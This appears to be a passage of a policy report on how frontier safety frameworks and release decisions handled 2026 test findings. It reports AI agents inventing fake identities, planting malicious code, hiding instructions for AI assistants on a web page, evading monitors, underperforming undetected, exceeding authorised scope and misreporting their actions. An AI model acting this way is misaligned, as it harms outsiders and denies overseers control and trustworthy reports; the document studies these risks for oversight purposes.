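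The EU code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The July attack doesn't meet that description, because AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the code also lists sources of risk that a developer must consider, and several fit the attack well. They include a model's ability to deceive, its tendency to collude with other models, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's legally protected interests. The agent's conduct is itself an indicator of these risks, whether or not it was skilful.

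Anthropic's threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", along with a moderate capacity for working autonomously and for subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out "sabotage leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", whether deliberately or inadvertently. A reckless model can therefore qualify even if it isn't scheming.

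The test case is relevant to one of these parts, because an agent that runs a fake reviewer for many hours has shown at least a moderate capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge. The case doesn't show how much anyone relies on the model or what the model has access to. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how developers train its successors or judge their safety.

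Once a model is over this threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that it will not carry out such sabotage. That argument would likely include evidence that the model lacks "the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". Fake identities count against that, because a model that lies to strangers to finish a task gives its users some reason to worry. Read literally, the quoted wording excludes them, since neither the maintainer nor the student was a user of Mythos 5, but such a narrow reading is hard to defend.

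The finding would therefore alter Anthropic's estimate of the risk without crossing a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, relies partly on the claim that "expected harm from known misalignment is low", and fake identities are evidence against a claim of this kind. The other incidents have already contributed to a change in one of the company's estimates. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cyber incidents, including attacks by three of its models during tests.

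The finding would have been closer to a criterion under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which had a threshold for autonomous replication. To replicate, a model would probably have to open accounts with outside services. In 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted further tests, because it had decided that replication skills at the original level did not require the stronger safeguards.

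OpenAI has no tracked category for loss of control. Its research categories, for which it is still developing tests, include autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance and bypassing safety mechanisms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google DeepMind has levels for "instrumental reasoning", which a model reaches when it understands its situation and can act stealthily enough that the company can't rule out that it would undermine human control. Using a fake reviewer is a kind of stealth, but the agent directed it at outsiders, not at the people running the test.

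| Framework | False identities | Malicious code | Result for the test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not mentioned | Criterion, but only as exploits | Not Critical; weak indicator for High |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Indicator, as evidence of a propensity to deceive | Not mentioned | No threshold crossed; weakens the argument for safety |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Possible indicator | Possible indicator | No level reached |
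| EU code of practice | Indicator, as deception | Indicator, through exploits and scaling | No fixed threshold; the developer must assess it |

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* more recently proposed thresholds that the whole industry would share. It suggests basing them mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and letting developers pass the first one only if they can monitor their models well enough. Using fake identities would not affect a model's perplexity, but if a monitor missed an agent planning to use one, that would be a reason not to let the developer proceed.

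### Uplift

*Uplift* is the ability a model adds to what people could do without it. Researchers would measure it by giving similar people the same task, time and money, with and without the model, and comparing the results. The July test had no such comparison because AISI did not ask any human to try to get malware into myNetwork.

Uplift depends on who receives it. In the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, an expert who switched to the automated system would have saved time but gained little else, while someone who could write only spam would have gained a great deal. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds reflect this difference. The first concerns significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the second concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

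The assessment also depends on what the model is compared with. For the second weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In a separate draft framework for rating jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards), it uses today's tools instead. Anthropic's example, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A model that found the flaw before its disclosure would have given attackers a major advantage, but one that finds it now gives them none, because existing scanners and models can find it too.

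A moving comparison makes sense for deciding whether one jailbreak is urgent, but it has a serious drawback for thresholds because it can miss gradual increases. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by a fifth over the previous model. No single release looks alarming, but after five releases the chance is about two and a half times what it was (1.2 to the fifth power). A comparison with a fixed starting point would show the full increase.

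### Does such a finding cross no threshold?

One argument that the results don't reach a capability threshold is that thresholds concern severe harm, and a small project's users losing some passwords is not harm on that scale. Another is that the model provides little uplift. A teenager can register a GitHub account under a false name in a few minutes and find working malware in public collections, so a model that does both gives nobody an ability they lacked.

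This is true of each act separately, but combining them well is much harder. In 2024 an engineer discovered, partly by luck, a hidden backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful code for more than two years to earn the maintainer's trust. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, had pressed the maintainer to share control of the project. Without the discovery, the attackers could have gained access to a vast number of servers. False identities and malicious code can lead to severe harm, but this attempt took more skill and patience than most people have.

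Some people think the July finding matters more than the simple argument implies. They cite the agent's autonomy, its persistence and the scale at which others could repeat what it did.

Scale is the easiest to put into numbers. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds. In an invented example, a person can make 10 careful attempts a month, each with a 2 percent chance of success, for an expected 0.2 successes a month. If the same person can run agents that make 1,000 attempts a month at 1 percent each, the expected number rises to 10, fifty times as many, even though each attempt is less likely to succeed. A comparison of the quality of single attempts alone would show no uplift.

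OpenAI's framework takes scale into account. One of its five tests for tracking a risk is whether the harm is "net new", and the comparison covers the scale and cost of an attack as well as whether anyone could carry it out. But the calculation treats the attempts as independent, and they would not be. GitHub can suspend hundreds of similar accounts at once, and a maintainer who spots the malware can warn the others. Ten successes against small projects may also do less damage than one against a widely used library, where the code usually gets a closer review. So scale strengthens the case for the High level, but evaluators would need to know how often such attacks get past real maintainers, which AISI's simulations can't measure.

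The evidence on persistence is weaker. The July agent kept going for 34.5 hours, which is impressive for an agent, but a determined person could do the same. An attack like the one on XZ Utils would require an agent to keep up several believable identities for months or years, and the July test does not show that Mythos 5 could do this.

Autonomy is the most important of the three because it undermines the use of uplift, which measures what a model adds to the abilities of somebody who wants to do harm. In July, nobody wanted to do harm. Any of AISI's testers could presumably have opened a false account and attacked myNetwork, but none of them would have done so without the agent. An attack that nobody asked for should therefore be compared with no attack at all, and it matters little that a teenager could have done the same.

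The simple argument mostly succeeds for misuse. One refused pull request is weak evidence that a model would let malicious people do severe harm. The argument fails for misaligned models because it rests on a comparison that doesn't apply to them. The stronger objection in their case is the size of the harm, since a model that invents people to capture a test flag is still a long way from raising the odds of a global catastrophe. Measuring that gap would require evidence about what the model would do with much greater access.

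### What did count for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached its Critical rating for Astra in two steps. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on a few days of internal results and the views of experts. On 18 August, it still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

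Its evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. The score could partly reflect memory, because the model's training data may have included descriptions of the flaws. OpenAI therefore built a newer version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. On this version, Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text. It also found and used two unreported flaws during the test.

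The experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working exploit chain, a series of exploits in which each one makes the next possible. When the browser opened a prepared file, the chain escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

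The exploit chains were at least *working* on the five grades of capability, and they succeeded against software whose makers had tried hard to prevent such attacks. They involved no fake identity, false reviewer or malware that a person had to be tricked into accepting. Earlier versions of the miraholt31 dropper also worked, but the dropper needed a maintainer's approval to reach anyone.

The published evidence does not quite match the wording of the threshold. The first Critical condition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention, and OpenAI describes exploits in one browser and one operating system, from assessments that experts led. OpenAI does not say how much the experts helped or how many other systems they tried. Its summary for general readers is also milder and refers to a model "with the right tools and access" that needs no person "guiding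 each step". Astra's results are strong evidence of a dangerous ability, and treating the model as Critical is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't confirm from these results that Astra meets every part of the condition.

Irregular's independent results point the same way and also show a limit. For Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company used a suite called FrontierCyber, which sets goals on real, current software and hardware without planting any flaw for the model to find. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, or 38 percent, compared with 34, or 15 percent, for GPT-5.6 Sol:

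| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular did not predict difficulty very accurately below the top level. Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The overall increase is therefore more informative than the results at any one level.

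Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed. In a widely used database system, it built an exploit that would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found that an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them. It also broke into the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another exploit to escape the sandbox. Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token, which is relevant to the argument about scale.

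In a second suite, which tests whole multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent. Astra scored 52 percent on evasion, or avoiding detection, barely above Sol's 51. Of the skills Irregular measured, evasion is probably the closest to what the July agent needed for its concealed code.

Irregular concludes that attackers could use Astra to put real systems at meaningful risk, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding. Both could be right if the companies mean different things by "hardened", or if OpenAI's experts were better at drawing out the model's abilities. If Astra did break out of a hardened browser unaided, its failures in Irregular's tests do not disprove that, but they are evidence against its being able to attack "many" hardened systems successfully.

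Fake identities played no part in the rating, but they matter to the safeguards OpenAI must have in place afterwards. For a model at the Critical level, the company requires safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, during development as well as after release. OpenAI therefore reports on Astra's alignment as well as its cyber abilities. Bad conduct in tests would not make a model Critical, but it would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

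## How the findings have affected release decisions

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the top of its own scale, on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later. A company can still release a model with a top rating, but it must strengthen its safeguards, and someone must then decide whether they are good enough.

### From a test result to a decision

Researchers usually begin by trying to reproduce a finding, because a single result may be due to chance or a faulty test. Anthropic did this by simulating parts of its own incidents and running several models through the simulations. The developer then tests separately whether the filters and monitors around the released product would have stopped the model, because evaluators often switch off the classifiers. After that, the developer describes the remaining risk in a system card or a longer risk report, and someone with the authority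 to do so decides whether to accept it.

A company can also act before it has finished any of this. On 7 August, OpenAI knew only that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It still expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the veto points in Anthropic's policy for big advances in capability: the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members. The blogger calls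 these "soft" commitments because Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

Nobody outside the two companies had to approve any of the four decisions that follow. AISI and METR test models by agreement with the developers. They can publish what they find or stop cooperating, but they cannot forbid a launch. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has confirmed that Astra went through the company's standard testing process with the US government, which asked for no changes. The European Commission comes closest to having the power to stop a release. Since August 2026, it has been able under the EU's AI Act to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU, and to fine the company for refusing. But it does not approve models before they go on sale.

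Some people want governments to have more power over AI training and releases. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June that the US government should be able to block releases. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objects that a bill Anthropic later shared with Congress would set an enormously high bar for blocking a release. Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled this better, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

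### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

OpenAI treats misuse of Astra and unauthorised action by Astra as two separate routes to severe harm. Each needs its own safeguards, because a filter that detects criminal requests may allow a legitimate task that the agent then pursues by criminal means.

OpenAI restricted access to Astra to guard against misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. Everyone else gets a model that refuses more requests. In a test using requests designed to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

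That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If ten such requests were independent, at least one would succeed about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and reviews activity afterwards for signs of abuse. For accounts it considers higher-risk, it has the model refuse a wider range of requests.

An outsider can also hijack an honest user's agent, as the July agent tried to do when it hid instructions for AI assistants on the myPhotos page. In OpenAI's tests of such attacks, the share that the model resisted rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent, so the failure rate fell from nearly 4 in 100 to about 2 in 1,000.

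The evidence on unauthorised action includes the planted flag that Astra never attacked. OpenAI also tested how Astra reacts just after "auto-review", an automated check on an agent's actions, has blocked something. The agent could give up, look for a safer way, retry a similar command, or exploit a poor configuration to bypass the check. OpenAI counted the last two as failures and reports that Astra never tried to get round the check.

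An auto-review refusal sets a very clear boundary, but nearly all of Astra's out-of-bounds runs in AISI's simulations came when the instructions did not mention the internet. Neither the refusals nor the planted flag reproduces that situation, so good results on them are only modest evidence that Astra would behave well in it.

The second layer of protection is a set of classifiers that monitors a customer's agent whenever it uses tools. The classifiers check the agent's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the system may then ask the user to review the action. If the agent runs through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

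This monitor depends partly on what the model writes down, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra could underperform on tests without being noticed when researchers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI says that these results come largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

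That reply is fair about Astra's own inclinations, but it does not settle the doubt about the monitor's reliability. Two safeguards multiply each other's protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent attempts something unauthorised in one task in 1,000 and the monitor misses a tenth of the attempts. One task in 10,000 then ends in an unauthorised act. But if the agent makes most of its attempts when its written reasoning looks innocent, the monitor might miss eight tenths of them, and unauthorised acts would be eight times as common.

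OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release, but it kept amending the supporting evidence afterwards. It added caveats to the alignment section after six days. It also revised its account of "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on its reasoning about how testers will grade or monitor it, which undermines the meaning of the result. On 22 September it replaced some of the alignment evaluations with updated versions and added Astra's scores on them. Customers who read the card on the day of release saw a more confident statement than those who read it a week later.

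OpenAI said it restricted access because of the Critical rating. It said it paused some training, including some of Astra's, and built the planted-flag test because of the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra played no part. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, also links the attack to the change in launch strategy.

The evidence that AISI's findings affected release decisions is weaker. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists the 19 unsanctioned actions of July among results that were forcing developers to rethink their assumptions, but this is Axios' context for the delay, not OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI included AISI's simulations of Astra itself in the system card but did not mention them in any of the seven points of its launch summary. It released Astra knowing that the model had invented people and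 planted malicious code in simulations.

One possible defence of that choice is that AISI tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes. The results therefore don't show whether the monitor would have stopped the attacks. However, OpenAI bases its argument that its production safeguards would have worked on a retrospective test of the Hugging Face case, in which agents broke into systems. An agent that opens an account and posts a friendly review may be harder for a monitor to detect, because each action looks ordinary on its own.

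### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved over its conduct

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it had not accurately disclosed its actions. Engadget reports that it also used external tools and services without asking permission.

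Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. This improvement may be connected with the model's faults. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. An agent that treats every obstacle as something to overcome will finish more tasks, but it will also overcome some obstacles that somebody put there on purpose. The July agent is an extreme example of this.

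OpenAI had already released a model rated Critical, and Jain objected to how GPT-6.1 Astra tended to behave, so capability thresholds do not explain this decision. Findings about a model's tendencies can therefore stop a release, even though the Preparedness Framework does not base its thresholds on them.

The reasons do not include fake identities. Jain described a model deceiving its own users about its work, whereas the July agent deceived strangers to get its work done. A model could have either fault without the other.

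In the days before the announcement, an agent in training had slipped through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company had paused training and other tool use for its most capable models. On the day of the announcement, AISI published its comparison of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, with two older models. Jain cited OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1, which AISI's comparison did not cover. Eastern Eye reports the comparison alongside the decision, so a quick reader could wrongly conclude that AISI's results led to it. Public attention may have made OpenAI stricter, but nobody at the company has given it as a reason.

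Jain's published remarks include no scores or pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how far short GPT-6.1 Astra fell. Jain also said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, but did not say what it does with GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Since the summer, OpenAI has required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before its staff can widely use them as coding agents, and a model that fails the public standard might still pass this internal one.

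OpenAI is keeping the same base model for later versions. It plans to look for the cause of the problems and reward the right behaviour in further training. AISI's December test of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, measured only hacking skill, so it does not show that OpenAI has solved the problems with scope and honesty.

### Mythos 5: already in use when the finding came

Anthropic had made its main release decision about this class of model before AISI found anything. Amodei writes that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made none generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. In the meantime, it offered them only to selected partners for defensive work. He says the company lost much of a several-month lead as a result. He says Anthropic waited because it needed those safeguards and wanted to give defenders a chance to prepare, and he does not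 mention what the model might do without being asked.

Invited organisations were already using Mythos 5 by the time of AISI's test at the end of July. In its published responses, Anthropic describes changes to how it trains, tests and monitors its models, but does not announce that it is withdrawing Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) discusses AISI's test together with the three break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed in July. It attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security as well as to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. By September, Anthropic had made its monitoring more thorough and hardened the environments in which it trains and tests models. It had also set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. AISI's finding is one stated reason for these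 changes, but Anthropic was responding to all the incidents at once, so it is impossible to say which changes it would have made in response to AISI's finding alone.

In September, Anthropic reported how its safeguards would have handled its three main incidents. Fable 5's classifiers and the company's new live monitors, which can stop an agent during a run, did best. The other two safeguards it tested each missed one incident.

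This evidence supports the release of Fable 5 better than that of Mythos 5. iTnews reports that the invited organisations receive Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers. If so, the model that behaved worst in these tests lacks the safeguard with the best record in them. Classifiers would get in the way of these customers, who are professionals doing defensive security work, but that work is also the setting most similar to the tests in which Mythos 5 misbehaved. Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, "where Claude is not being instructed to conduct a cyberattack". That reassurance applies least to people who use the model to test defences by attacking them.

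The September check also left out AISI's transcripts. The classifiers would probably have stopped the July agent too, since it openly set out to solve a capture-the-flag task, the kind of activity they detect.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic rates the remaining risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. It supports this rating with four claims: its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and it would probably limit any catastrophic harm that still arose. The July attack bears mainly on the second claim. It also bears somewhat on the third, because Anthropic's own tests had failed to reveal the conduct.

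The report came out in August and covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, ten days before AISI's test began. One reason SC Media gives for the rating's rise from "very low" is a set of incidents that includes attacks by three models. The attacks appear to be the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. AISI's finding may have contributed to the higher rating, but the timing alone does not establish that it did.

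### Opus 5.5 and the new pre-release tests

Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. In September it announced that it had added tests specifically for this behaviour, including a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that cannot be solved within the permitted scope. An agent passes this test if it gives up rather than going outside that scope.

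Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on the simulated version of this task. They also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning among Anthropic's production models on a new test that the company had kept out of training.

These results could not have informed every release. AISI already had Opus 5 in July, before anyone had built the new tests, so for that model they were a check after the fact. The tests are more likely to have informed the release of Opus 5.5, which came about two weeks after Anthropic announced that they were part of its pre-release routine. However, the September assessment gives no result for Opus 5.5, and the figures for earlier models are not evidence about it. The "low" rating from August applies to the models of mid-July, so it does not cover Opus 5.5 either.

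The incidents are a documented reason for the new tests of Opus 5.5, but no documentation shows that the tests decided whether to release it, or that any particular score would have stopped the release. Anthropic calls the rate of about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concerning, but it has not said what rate would be acceptable. It doubts how far the figures apply to real use, because the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. That caution is justified, but it makes the test hard to use as a condition for release, because a company under pressure to launch can always discount a bad score as a possible effect of the simulation.

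Anthropic's policy doesn't settle how test findings should affect a release. Calvin criticises the third version, from February, for abandoning commitments to slow down or stop if the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a test turns out to be faulty, as several did in 2026, but it also leaves the decision to the judgement of the people who built the model.

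### Short tests, self-assessment and redactions

Outside testers often have little time before a release. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with Astra. Evaluators get longer when a launch doesn't depend on their work. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. For the investigation of the four break-ins, Anthropic agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend, with access to additional transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. These terms are much better, but an investigation after a release can at most lead a company to withdraw the model or change the next one.

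A second criticism is that developers write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean themselves. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, including Astra's, resigned in October. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reproduces his statement, in which he writes that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He criticizes their culture and doubts that new rules alone would fix it.

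The developers concede part of this. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as writing in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company was more specific in its October filing for a planned share sale, where it described models interfering with the systems that grade or oversee them and said that monitoring does not cover every deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. These incidents had already happened, although companies have legal reasons to list even hypothetical risks in such filings. The problem applies to the Risk Report, which includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment.

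METR's two reviews of the Risk Report offer a partial check on Anthropic's judgement. METR lives on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains. The first review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, appeared on 20 October and covers the threat to which fake identities are most relevant. The second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November and concerns models that speed up AI research. The terms were quite different:

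| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The private report, other internal data and staff interviews |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Extensive, including findings important to METR's conclusions |
| METR's view of the risk | Low, with doubts about the method | Low, but a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

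On the October conclusion, thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. This gives Anthropic's rating some support, though the support would be stronger if METR had been able to check the facts. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's report, so they would have had little chance of noticing if Anthropic had misread its own test results. Anthropic's right to veto publication is a defect in principle, but it seems to have had little effect in this case. Jurkovic and colleagues say that they made only minor changes after hearing from Anthropic, and that none of their conclusions changed.

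In November, METR had much more information. It agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Although this disagreement is not about fake identities, it matters for any decision that relies on a developer's judgment of whether its models have passed its own thresholds, because it emerged when outsiders saw the data. One case is not enough to establish how often outside access would lead to such disagreements.

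Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's acknowledgement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He also promises a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its own policy.

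McCandlish's argument is sound for facts about what speeds up research but would be weak for facts about how an agent behaved. A rival learns little about building a stronger model from the reasoning that led Mythos 5 to upload malicious code to PyPI, and Anthropic accepted this when it published that transcript. OpenAI has not yet given outsiders a comparable record of the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.
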